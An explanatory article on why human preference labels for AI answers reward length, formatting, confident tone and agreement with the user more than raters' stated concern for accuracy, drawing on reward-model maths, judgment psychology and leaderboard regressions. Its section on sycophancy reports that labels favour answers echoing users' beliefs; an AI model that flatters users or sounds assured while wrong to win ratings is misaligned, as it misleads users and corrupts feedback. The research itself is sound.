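# What raters of AI answers say they value and what their preference labels reward

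## Preference labels, stated criteria and measured drivers

A preference label records which of two or more answers from a language model a person judged better. The people who make these judgments, called raters, may be paid annotators or ordinary users who vote on a website. Developers use the labels to compare models and, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to train them. Raters asked what they value in an answer usually put correctness at or near the top. Researchers who analyse the labels find that length, formatting, an assertive tone and the absence of a refusal also predict which answer raters prefer. The difference matters because ordinary training uses only the labels, not what raters say about them.

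A rater's stated reason for a preference can differ from what the label rewards, as in this invented example. A rater reads the question "Why is it hotter in summer?" and two answers. The first says in two sentences that the cause is probably the tilt of the Earth's axis, since in summer your half of the planet leans towards the Sun. The second has a heading and three paragraphs. It says that the Earth's orbit is an oval, gives the nearest and farthest distances from the Sun as 147 and 152 million kilometres, and states without hedging that summer comes when the Earth is nearest. The rater picks the second answer and writes "more accurate" in the comment box. Its distances are right, but its explanation is wrong, because the Earth is nearest the Sun in early January, in the middle of the northern winter.

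An honest, careful rater who cares a lot about accuracy but doesn't know why summer is hot could easily make this choice and give this reason.

### From a comparison to a reward model

A rater reads two answers to a prompt, the text that a user typed, and follows a set of instructions to pick the better one. The answers may come from the same model or from two different models. Developers like this format because judging answers is easier than writing them. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert notes that people can reliably say which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one themselves.

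The rating interface affects what a preference label can record. Anthropic's early research interface used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so raters had to favor one answer, while Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between answers, allowed ties. Most developers reduce the result to "chosen" and "rejected" before training and make little use of written comments. Companies rarely publish the instructions they give raters, though OpenAI released those for InstructGPT, its 2022 model trained on human feedback. These instructions contain pages of guidance on ranking answers by how helpful, truthful and harmless they are.

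From many such labels, developers fit a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The usual tool is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,a) - r(x,b))}}$$

In the formula, $x$ is the prompt, and $a$ and $b$ are the two answers. The left side is the probability that a rater who has read $x$ will choose $a$ over $b$. On the right side, $r(x,a)$ and $r(x,b)$ are the reward model's scores for the two answers, and $e$ is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. The right side is the logistic function, which converts any difference between the scores into a number between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 0.5 probability of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's probability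 to about 0.73, and a lead of two points raises it to about 0.88. Developers fit the model by adjusting $r$ to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. They then use $r$ to select other models' outputs or to train those models.

The formula has no term for a rater's reasons. The comparison about summer enters it only as one win for the long answer, without the words "more accurate". If longer answers win more often over thousands of comparisons than their content would justify, the formula will fit the data better if $r$ rises with length. According to Lambert, this one number has to reflect honesty, helpfulness, tone, format and length, as well as the rater's psychology and culture and the design of the interface.

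### What "more accurate" can refer to

Four things lie behind the rater's comment, and it is easy to run them together.

| Term | What it is | In the example | How researchers find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed criterion | The quality that the instructions tell raters to judge by | "Choose the more truthful answer" | Read the instructions |
| Professed criterion | The quality that a rater says matters | "Accuracy matters most to me" | Survey raters, or ask for the reason behind a choice |
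| Perceived attribute | A quality that the rater reports seeing in an answer | The long answer seems accurate | Ask raters to score each answer for that quality |
| Measured driver | A feature of answers that predicts or changes the label | Perhaps the length, the figures or the flat tone | Analyse many labels statistically, or alter one feature and see whether choices change |

Stated criteria include both the instructed and the professed criterion, which can differ. Lambert considers it an open question whether annotators follow their instructions or their own values. Some studies have no instructed criterion. For example, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, told raters scoring overall quality to use whatever criteria they felt were important.

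The last row includes "perhaps" because a single label is not enough to identify its driver. The long answer about summer differs from the short one in half a dozen ways, and any of them could have determined the rater's choice.

Raters' stated criteria can differ from the measured drivers of their labels. Raters say that accuracy decides their choices, but their labels shift with length or tone even when accuracy stays the same. One rater may think a longer answer is more accurate and choose it for that reason, applying the stated criterion but misjudging the answer. Another may see that both answers are equally correct, prefer the polished one, and afterwards give accuracy as the reason. Better fact-checking would help the first rater but do little for the second. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), which compares surveys with ratings in the public PRISM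 dataset, makes the related point that a reason can correctly describe what the rater perceived without identifying the features that produced the perception.

### Hidden qualities and visible cues

Psychologists were studying this problem decades before people began rating chatbots. Their main tool is the lens model, which goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik. It describes how a judge infers a quality they can't observe directly from cues they can. The Brunswik Society (2025) calls these cues "proximal" because they are directly available to the judge, while the quality being judged, known as the criterion, is only distantly available. For a rater, an answer's length, headings and tone are proximal, while its truth is distal unless the rater checks it.

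*A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* gives a medical example. Physicians examined biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, and estimated how long each patient would survive. The researcher correlated these estimates with how many months the patients actually lived. This correlation, called achievement, measures how good the judgments were.

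The standard mathematical version, which *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* sets out, consists of two regressions on the same cues:

$$Y_e = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \beta_{e,j} X_j + \epsilon_e \qquad\qquad Y_i = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \beta_{i,j} X_j + \epsilon_i$$

The $X_j$ are the $k$ cues. $Y_e$ is the true state of affairs, and $Y_i$ is the individual's judgment of it. Each $\beta_{e,j}$ measures how strongly cue $j$ is associated with $Y_e$, and each $\beta_{i,j}$ measures how much weight the individual gives that cue. The two $\epsilon$ terms are the parts of $Y_e$ and $Y_i$ that the cues don't explain.

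The two equations show why style can influence ratings of AI answers without biasing them. If longer answers tend to be more accurate, $\beta_e$ for length is positive, and a rater who can't check the facts is right to give length some weight. That weight is a problem when $\beta_i$ for length is well above $\beta_e$ on a common scale, or has the opposite sign. A researcher needs data for both equations to tell these cases apart, but studies of raters often have data only for the second.

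Policy capturing means estimating the second equation alone. The researcher collects a person's judgments on many cases whose cues vary and uses the regression to estimate the weight of each cue. They also ask the person how much each cue counted. Self-insight is the match between the reported weights and the estimated ones.

Slovic and Lichtenstein (1971) reviewed the early work in *Comparison of Bayesian and regression approaches to the study of information processing*. Much of that work studied clinical psychologists diagnosing patients from personality-test scores and stockbrokers valuing shares. Slovic and Lichtenstein concluded that self-insight was poor. Every study that allowed the comparison had found serious discrepancies between the weights people said they gave to each piece of information and the weights inferred from their judgments.

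### The stockings, and the replies to them

Six years later, the social psychologists Nisbett and Wilson made the best-known case against trusting such reports. They reviewed how well people can describe their own mental processes and added several small experiments. In one, they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly, virtually everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

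Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that some people may have denied the effect to avoid looking silly, and that in several of the experiments another influence may have mattered more than the one under study. The stocking experiment is also a limited guide to how raters behave, because the stockings were identical and no difference in quality could justify a choice, whereas two AI answers nearly always differ in ways that could.

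Their explanation has held up better than any single experiment. They proposed that people explain a choice by working out what would plausibly lead someone to make it, rather than by remembering how they decided. To test this, Nisbett and a colleague varied five facts in the file of a woman applying to be a counsellor, such as her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Readers' reports of how the facts had affected their view of her intelligence correlated 0.94 with the true effects, but for how much they liked her, the correlation was −0.31. Outsiders who guessed what each fact would do, without seeing the file, were about as accurate as the readers on both. Both groups were accurate about intelligence because people generally know which facts should affect a judgement of it.

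A rater relying on such a theory would say they chose one factual answer over another because it was "more accurate". In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) found that most raters of AI answers would justify an answer they had not chosen when it was secretly swapped in for the one they had.

Nisbett and Wilson agreed that the policy-capturing studies had found serious discrepancies between reported and captured weights, but noted that almost all had also found at least some match. They attributed the match to training, since clinicians and stockbrokers learn explicit rules for weighing evidence and can recite them. The same doubt applies to a paid rater who has just read pages of instructions about truthfulness. Nisbett and Wilson proposed checking whether something else would predict a person's captured weights equally well, such as the rules the person had learned or the person's guess about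 a typical colleague. A person's report would be evidence of self-knowledge only if it predicted the weights better than these alternatives.

In *Subjective Versus Statistical Importance Weights*, John and Edwards (1978) wrote that newer studies had not confirmed the pessimistic 1971 verdict, and criticised Nisbett and Wilson for repeating it. In their first experiment, nine students priced 100 imaginary diamonds from scores for cut, colour, clarity and carat, and saw the true price after every guess. The students then said how much each attribute mattered. Across this experiment and a second one, with 17 people in all, prices computed from the reported weights closely matched prices computed from the true ones. The reported weights matched the students' own guesses less well. Over the last fifty diamonds, the median correlation with their guesses was 0.70 for the reported ratio weights and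 0.80 for the regression weights. The task also made accurate reports easier, because it had only four named attributes and gave constant feedback. Raters of AI answers face an open-ended list of features and seldom learn whether they chose well.

More recent work meets the test that Nisbett and Wilson set. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues ran five studies in which people chose between options that differed on several attributes and then described how they had chosen. The researchers compared these descriptions with computational models of the choices. People often knew how they had decided, and they were more accurate than well-informed observers. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues on philosophical grounds that sceptics have tested the wrong thing, because introspection should reveal the process of deciding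 and the stocking study asked about its causes.

A mismatch between reported and captured weights is weaker evidence of self-ignorance than it seems. Rakow's *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery* (2014) points out that the researcher reconstructs a person's policy twice, once by statistics and once by asking, and that either reconstruction can fail. The regression may leave out a cue that mattered, or the questionnaire may not let people express what they know. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* gives some reason to worry about the questionnaire. Researchers showed 32 British family doctors a set of prescribing policies that included their own, and the doctors were no better at recognising the policy they had stated than the one derived statistically from their decisions. Chen and colleagues, citing Slovic and Lichtenstein as well as Reilly and Doherty's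 *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (1992), take the view that self-insight is real but partial and depends on how one measures it.

### What a convincing demonstration needs

To show that raters reward something other than what they say they value, a study needs a record of what they say, preferably from the same people who produced the labels. Nisbett and Wilson expected explanations to become more stereotyped the longer people wait to give them, so a reason typed right after the choice is better evidence than one given in a survey weeks later.

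It also needs a measure of what affects the labels. A regression can provide feature weights, which are the estimated effects of each feature with the other measured features held constant. But features of answers tend to be correlated. Long answers, for example, usually have more headings and more figures. John and Edwards explained in an earlier experiment on reported weights that when attributes rise and fall together, good and bad sets of weights make nearly the same predictions, so the data can't distinguish between them. The alternative is a controlled perturbation, in which the researcher changes one property of an answer and tries to keep the rest the same.

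Finally, someone other than the raters has to check whether the answers are correct. The label and comment in the summer example are notable only because the long answer was wrong.

Existing studies tend to have only two of these three records. Hosking and colleagues, using 2023 models such as Falcon 40B and Llama 2 13B, had one group of raters score overall quality and another mark errors. They also varied how assertive the answers were and checked a subset of 300 examples for each type of error themselves. They could therefore measure what drove the quality scores and compare the raters' error marks with their own, but they did not ask the raters who scored quality which criteria they were using. Chen and colleagues have both the stated criteria and the ratings of 1,396 people, for answers from 21 models of the same period. They assessed factuality using quantities computed from the text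 and participants' perceptions, so their data can show whether people who say they value factual answers reward answers that seem factual, but not whether those answers were true.

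## Regression of labels on the features of answers

Most of what researchers know about what preference labels reward comes from regression. They take existing labels, describe each answer by its features, and estimate how much each feature adds to an answer's chance of being preferred. They don't need to question the raters, so they can use the method even on votes that strangers cast years ago. Its weakness is that the estimates depend on which features the researchers include and on who or what scores them.

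### Turning comparisons into weights

The researcher lists features and scores both answers in each pair on every one. A program can count words and headings, but a person or, now often, another language model has to judge qualities such as friendliness or correctness. The researcher then calculates the difference between the two answers' scores on each feature. Some studies keep only the sign of the difference: +1 if an answer has more of the feature than the other, −1 if it has less, and 0 if they are equal.

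Next comes a logistic regression, which the researcher fits to the raters' choices just as developers fit a reward model:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1 d_1 + w_2 d_2 + \cdots + w_k d_k)}}$$

Here $d_j$ is the difference between answers $a$ and $b$ on feature $j$, and $w_j$ is the weight of that feature. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a weighted sum of named features in place of the reward model's scores. In effect, the researcher builds a very small reward model and then examines the weights.

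The weights are in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of winning (the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing). An even contest has log-odds of 0. Contributions from different features add up on this scale, so it shows how one feature trades off against another.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* that users of Chatbot Arena would pick the answer with fewer severe errors 62.86% of the time if the two answers matched in every other measured way. They call this percentage the "degree of preference". It converts to a weight of about 0.53, which is the natural logarithm of the odds (0.6286 / 0.3714, or 1.69).

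Of the two answers about summer, the short one is right, and the long one is wrong but better formatted. Suppose length has a weight of 0.30 and formatting a weight of 0.25 (both numbers are invented).

| Feature | Short answer compared with long | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer severe errors | +1 | 0.53 | +0.53 |
| Longer | −1 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| Better formatted | −1 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
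| Total | | | −0.02 |

The formula converts a total of −0.02 into a 49.5% chance that a rater prefers the short, correct answer. The invented weights for length and formatting are not large. Length alone would move a 50% chance only to 57%, and formatting alone only to 56%, but together they cancel the penalty for a serious mistake.

### Errors that lower a quality score

Hosking and colleagues applied the same idea to quality scores instead of comparisons. They gathered 900 responses to requests for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Four models wrote most of the responses, and the rest were human-written reference texts. One group of raters scored quality from 1 to 5, and a separate group checked for ten types of error: factual mistakes, inconsistency with the material in the prompt, self-contradiction, irrelevance, repetition, wrong format, bad grammar, harmful content,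 acting as if the chatbot were a person, and refusing a reasonable request.

They then fitted a Lasso regression, which is a linear regression with a penalty on the total size of the weights. The penalty sets weights that add little to the fit to exactly zero. Each remaining weight is the predicted drop in the quality score, in points, when that error is present. Six of the ten errors kept a nonzero weight. Refusal lowered the predicted score the most, while factual errors and inconsistency lowered it much less. The other four errors, which include harmful content, were also the rarest. Each occurred in under 1% of responses, so the data can't show whether raters mind harmful content.

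One group scored the quality of the answers and another marked their errors. This separation mattered because the second group also gave quality scores, and these followed the errors more closely than the first group's scores did. Working through a checklist of errors had apparently primed the second group to care about them.

Having one group mark errors and another score the answers distorts the regression weights, especially the one for factuality. Crowdworkers agreed closely about which responses were refusals (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) and less closely about which contained factual errors (0.64). In a follow-up experiment, crowdworkers marked factual errors in 4.3% of ordinary answers, whereas the researchers found them in 20.3% of the answers they checked themselves. An error that the marking group missed counts in the regression as no error, even if someone in the scoring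 group noticed it and lowered the score. This reduces the weight for factuality. Refusals are easy to spot, so the problem affects their weight much less. The low weight for factuality is consistent with raters who don't mind factual errors, but also with raters who mind them a good deal and seldom notice them.

The error marks were not independent of each other either. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed a response that the same model had written for a different prompt. Crowdworkers rightly marked these responses as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, despite instructions to judge facts regardless of the request. A bad overall impression seems to have affected the individual marks.

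Hosking and colleagues tested the regression's stability by dropping each error type in turn, and the remaining weights barely changed. This gives some reassurance that overlap among the ten error types didn't distort the weights, but the test can't detect the influence of anything outside the list, such as length. When they plotted quality against length, scores rose as responses got longer until repetition became a problem, a pattern that a single weight for length would have missed.

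### Errors, length and admitted limits in Chatbot Arena

Li and colleagues used a longer list of 29 features and the votes of real users. They sampled 5,240 pairs of answers from single-turn Chatbot Arena conversations of 2023, leaving out ties. The pairs covered ten kinds of task plus a group of unsafe requests. GPT-4-Turbo, then one of OpenAI's best models, scored both answers on properties such as clarity, friendliness, novelty and formatting. It also listed each answer's errors and classed them as minor, moderate or severe. A program counted the words and marked one answer as longer only if the other had fewer than 70% as many. The researchers fitted a separate regression to the users' votes for each kind of task, then did the same for the choices that 32 language models made between the same answers.

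The figures for errors, averaged over the kinds of task, are the best-known result:

| Chance of preferring the answer with fewer errors | Minor errors | Moderate errors | Severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human users | 49.01% | 52.45% | 62.86% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 50.11% | 58.00% | 76.19% |

Users showed no preference between answers with and without minor errors, and hardly any when the errors were moderate. For severe errors, GPT-4-Turbo's figure converts to a weight of about 1.16, more than twice the human weight of 0.53. If the summer example used 1.16 and kept the other, invented weights, the correct answer would be preferred 65% of the time instead of half the time.

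This comparison favours GPT-4-Turbo, because GPT-4-Turbo also labelled the errors. A mistake that the model can't recognise will be missing from the error labels and won't affect the model's own choices, so its choices will agree with the labels. A user who recognises the mistake and votes against the answer will seem to have voted for no reason. Four of the researchers checked 100 answers and accepted the whole list of errors for 75.

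Human votes are also noisier than GPT-4-Turbo's because they come from many people with different tastes. The fitted regressions predicted 78% of the human choices and 87% of GPT-4-Turbo's. Inconsistent voting shrinks all the weights towards zero, not just the one for errors, so the ranking of properties is a fairer guide here than the size of the weights. By that measure users did care about serious mistakes, since avoiding severe errors ranked among their three most favoured properties in eight of the eleven groups. The exceptions were advice, functional writing such as emails and job applications, and, more surprisingly, code.

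Length was among the top three properties in four groups: advice, code, knowledge questions, and communication (chit-chat and value judgements), where it ranked first. The regression included rich information as a separate property, so this isn't simply a preference for answers with more information, unless GPT-4-Turbo's 0-to-3 scores were too coarse to register the extra content.

Admitting limits was among the three least favoured properties in nine groups, all except exam questions and functional writing. The property covers any statement like "I cannot do something" as well as admissions of a mistake, so its low rank may reflect failure to help rather than a dislike of honesty. For example, a user who asks for today's football scores doesn't get them from a model that says it has no internet access. An authoritative tone was among the top three for exam questions and functional writing.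 GPT-4-Turbo had instructions to credit this tone even in answers that weren't fully correct.

### Agreement with the user

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) ran a similar regression to find out whether raters reward sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which crowdworkers compared answers from Anthropic's early models. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's stated beliefs.

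The resulting regression used a couple of dozen features that a person can read, and it predicted 71.3% of labels it had not been fitted to. A preference model trained on the same data predicted about 72%, but nobody can read its 52 billion parameters in the same way.

No single feature changed an answer's probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the most predictive features, though the top feature depended on how the researchers set up the analysis. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred, so training a model on these labels would encourage both qualities.

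The belief-matching figure combines the effects of two overlapping features, one for matching beliefs the user stated outright and one for matching beliefs the user only implied. Answers that do one often do the other, and the two estimates were more strongly correlated than any other pair. Sharma and colleagues judged the separate weights unreliable and reported only the combined effect.

Agreement is sometimes right, however. A good answer agrees with a user who says that Canberra is the capital of Australia. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones. They used a language model as a grader rather than rerunning the earlier regression. The model judged whether each claim by a user was valid and placed each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation.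 On two sets of test examples, it matched human judgements about 92% of the time. The researchers then counted how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one and subtracted how often it was the less agreeable one.

The gap was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, the dataset that Sharma and colleagues had used. It was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a newer dataset with raters from five countries. Ties were the most common outcome in all three. The gaps were often widest where agreement was appropriate. In HH-RLHF, the gap was 14.5 points for valid factual claims and 3.4 points for invalid claims about morals or personal relationships.

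This narrows the earlier finding but doesn't remove it. In Chatbot Arena, the gap for invalid moral and interpersonal claims was 23.4 points, the largest of those the researchers highlighted, while in Community Alignment raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer to such claims. The gaps are also raw differences, not feature weights. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't control for length or anything else, so the gaps may partly reflect agreeable answers being fuller or friendlier.

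### Length and formatting on public leaderboards

The largest samples come from websites that rank models by users' votes. Chatbot Arena does this with the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives each model a single strength. The site's research group, LMSYS, later added features of style to the same regression, and LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) gives the method and the results. In log-odds, the formula is:

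$$\log \frac{P(a \text{ beats } b)}{P(b \text{ beats } a)} = \beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f d_f$$

$\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the models that wrote answers $a$ and $b$. Each $d_f$ is the difference between the answers on a style feature, and $\gamma_f$ is that feature's weight. LMSYS divided each difference by the two answers' total for that feature, because twenty extra words matter more to a 20-word answer than to a 500-word one. It then scaled the differences so that each weight gives the effect of a one-standard-deviation difference.

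Without the terms for model strength, a good model that happened to write in bullet points would make bullet points look like a reason for winning.

LMSYS published the weights from three versions of the regression:

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |
| Both | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |

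Length has by far the largest weight, at 0.249. With that weight, an answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise evenly matched rival would win about 56% of the time. Controlling for style also changed the models' ranking. GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

The column for lists demonstrates the main hazard of the whole method. Lists have a weight of 0.111 when the regression leaves out length, and 0.031 when it includes it. Nothing about the voters changed. Answers with more lists tend to be longer, and a regression that has no term for length assigns some of its effect to lists. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. For small weights like these, its size is roughly:

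$$\gamma_{\text{lists, without length}} \approx \gamma_{\text{lists}} + \gamma_{\text{length}} \times \delta$$

Here $\delta$ is how much longer an answer tends to be, in standard deviations, for each extra standard deviation of lists, with the other features held constant. LMSYS's weights fit if $\delta$ is about 0.32, since 0.031 + 0.249 × 0.32 is 0.111.

The regression has no term for whether an answer is correct, so if longer answers are more often correct and voters sometimes notice, part of the length coefficient of 0.249 reflects voters' preference for correct answers. The strength terms account for one model being more accurate than another on average, but not for a particular answer being better than the same model's usual work. LMSYS acknowledged the problem and gave the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better.

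Researchers keep finding variables that the regression may have omitted. In April 2025, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added emoji and tone, using a Google model to label the tone. Length kept nearly the same weight, 0.238. A very positive tone had a weight of 0.029 and a negative one −0.043, while emoji made almost no difference. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, which covers a rival ranking from 2025, also controls for loading time, which readers can't see in the text of an answer. In May 2026, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the renamed site found two more biases in votes from a new format that turns some ordinary chats into comparisons. Users favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each bias.

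The most detailed recent analysis is *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), which uses about 137,000 votes on 116 models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.3. The votes come from Compar:IA, a site that the French government opened to the public in 2024. The paper estimates how each of five formatting features was related to winning, first alone, then together with the other four, and finally with length and several measures of language added. The figures below are changes in the odds of winning for a difference of one standard deviation in a feature.

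| Feature | Alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8% | +2.4% |

A regression on lists alone gives an effect of nearly 17%, but the effect is too small to distinguish from zero once all the other variables are included. The last column comes from a slightly smaller set of votes, but that explains little of the drop, since bold had an effect of 20.4% in that set before length and language were added.

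In the full regression, length raised the odds by 8.3% and varied vocabulary by 16.8%. These results aren't comparable with Chatbot Arena's, in which length had by far the largest effect, because LMSYS used relative differences and Zilinskas and colleagues used raw ones. The French regression also includes distinct words as a share of all words. This share automatically falls as an answer gets longer, so the regression can't cleanly separate its effect from that of length. The measure of varied vocabulary avoids this problem because it is calculated over 50 words at a time.

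Zilinskas and colleagues found that bold text had a much smaller effect on preference labels in conversations of several turns, while the effect of varied vocabulary hardly changed. Perhaps people who stay longer rely less on appearances, since bold text is visible before they start reading and varied vocabulary is not. But users decide whether to continue a conversation, so those who do may differ from those who stop, and may ask different questions.

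The full adjustment for style moved 36 of the 116 models by ten places or more, but comparisons with outside benchmarks gave no evidence that the adjusted ranking measured capability better. If the effects of style were pure bias, removing them should have brought the ranking closer to those benchmarks. The result counts against treating every style weight as an error to subtract, though it doesn't prove that style carries useful information, because benchmarks test different things from the questions people bring to a chatbot. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings side by side.

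### Features that nobody chose in advance

All these regressions start with a list of features that someone chose. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) instead derives the features from the answers, and applies this method to seven datasets, including Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF and PRISM.

They first converted each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, and subtracted one answer's embedding from the other's. The result represents how the two answers differ, but people can't interpret it directly. So they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to reconstruct its input from a few active features. Theirs had 32 features for each dataset, with about four active for any given pair.

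A language model then wrote a short description of each feature, such as "uses emojis", based on five pairs in which the feature was especially strong. To check the description, another model used it to label 300 other pairs. The researchers kept the feature only if those labels correlated significantly with its actual values. They had not yet used the raters' choices, so the features describe what raters had the opportunity to prefer.

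The last step brings in the labels. For each feature, the researchers fitted a logistic regression with two terms, one for the feature and one for the difference in word count:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell)}}$$

In the regression, $z_j$ is the strength of feature $j$ in the pair, $\ell$ is the difference in length, and $\alpha$ is a constant. Each coefficient $\beta_j$ was converted into the average difference in win rate between pairs where one answer has more of the feature and pairs where the other answer does, with length held constant.

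To see how much the features captured, they also fitted a regression on all of them together and compared its AUC with that of a reward model trained on the same labels. The AUC is the probability that a predictor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen pair that answer $a$ won than to a randomly chosen pair that it lost. Guessing gives 0.5. Averaged over the datasets, the features reached 0.672 and the reward model 0.766, so the readable features recovered about two thirds of the reward model's advantage over guessing. The other third comes from influences on the labels that have not yet been identified.

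In Chatbot Arena, Markdown formatting such as headings, lists and bold raised the win rate by 19 percentage points, and refusing the request lowered it by 31. The 19% for bold in the French votes is an increase in the odds, which moves an even contest to about 54%, whereas a change of 19 points in the win rate is like going from 40% to 59%. The Markdown figure comes from a regression that controls only for length, so it includes the effect of anything else that tends to accompany Markdown. This makes it more comparable to the "alone" column of the French table than to the other two.

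The 31 points that refusals lost reflect the appeal of what the other answer provided as well as any irritation at being turned down. When Movva and colleagues read the pairs with the strongest values for the refusal feature, they found that one answer had typically been right to refuse a toxic request while the other often supplied unsafe content. They later used the feature to find and relabel such votes. Among HH-RLHF's crowdworkers, by contrast, answers that went along with violent or illegal requests lost 14 points. An informal tone helped in Chatbot Arena and hurt in PRISM. A weight estimated from one group of raters, with its particular prompts and instructions, may not hold for another.

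Even a clear description of a feature can mislead. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability and eco-friendly options lost 34 points. The examples suggest that this was because sustainability had nothing to do with what the users had asked. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely reason, since three quarters of those raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Relevance was the omitted variable, and the method had no direct way to represent it because the features came from the answers without the prompts.

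Correctness is missing from these results because Movva and colleagues first removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding problems, although they kept doubtful cases. A preference for accuracy would be easiest to detect on the removed questions, where it is clearest that one answer is right and the other wrong. The results can show that refusing lowers an answer's chance of being preferred more than Markdown raises it, but not how accuracy ranks against style.

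## Experiments that change an answer's tone or plant errors in it

Experiments that change only one property of an answer avoid the regressions' problem with omitted variables, because only that property can have caused a change in the ratings.

One way to do this is to have a model rewrite the answer in a different style. A researcher could add "I think" and "probably" to the long, wrong answer about summer and see whether more raters notice the mistake. Another way is to plant errors in a correct answer and see how much its rating drops. Planting errors avoids a weakness of Hosking and colleagues' regression, which relied on crowdworkers to find the errors.

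The difficulty is keeping the rest as it was. A model that has instructions to sound unsure will probably also write less and commit itself to fewer facts. In the terms of the earlier regressions, the change in an answer's log-odds of winning is:

$$\Delta = w_{\text{tone}}\,\Delta d_{\text{tone}} + \sum_{j \neq \text{tone}} w_j\,\Delta d_j$$

Here $\Delta d_{\text{tone}}$ is how much the rewriting changed the tone, each $\Delta d_j$ is how much it changed some other feature $j$, and the $w$ terms are the weights. The experiment measures only the total, $\Delta$, which equals the effect of tone if the rewriting changed nothing else or if the effects of the other changes cancel out.

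### Hidden instructions to sound sure or unsure

Hosking and colleagues' second study used the same kinds of request as their first. Five models, including Llama 2 13B, answered the requests without hidden instructions and under each of four hidden instructions. One instruction was to be cautious and uncertain, as if unfamiliar with the topic, and another was to be authoritative and persuasive, as if very knowledgeable. The other two were to use short, simple words, as if talking to a child, or long words and technical terms, as an expert might.

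This produced 1,500 answers. One group of raters scored their quality from 1 to 5, a second marked seven types of error, and a third rated how assertive and complex the answers were, which confirmed that the instructions had worked. The instructions might also have changed how many errors the answers actually contained, so the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

The table gives the percentage of answers that the raters and the researchers marked as having each error, leaving out refusals.

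| Hidden instruction | Factual errors: raters | Factual errors: researchers | Inconsistent with prompt: raters | Inconsistent with prompt: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Sound sure | 2.2 | 24.6 | 2.6 | 19.3 |
| Sound unsure | 7.1 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 14.6 |
| Simple words | 5.1 | 25.0 | 4.1 | 16.7 |
| Complex words | 4.4 | 18.6 | 2.4 | 10.2 |

Raters marked factual errors three times as often in the unsure answers as in the sure ones, although the researchers found errors only half as often in the unsure answers. The raters were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. They earned 60p for each pair of answers, and their median pay was just over £13 an hour, which implies that they typically spent less than three minutes checking each pair for seven types of error.

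The instruction to sound unsure also raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and leaving out the refusals may have left easier requests. The remaining answers tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. Raters therefore had fewer errors to miss, which by itself would narrow the gap between their marks and the researchers'. But the pattern also holds in relative terms. Raters marked errors at 57% of the researchers' rate in unsure answers, 21% in ordinary ones and 9% in sure ones.

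Those percentages don't show that the raters and the researchers marked the same errors. Some of the marks on answers that sounded unsure may be false alarms from raters who assumed such answers were probably wrong. In that case, a cautious tone makes raters more suspicious but no better at finding mistakes.

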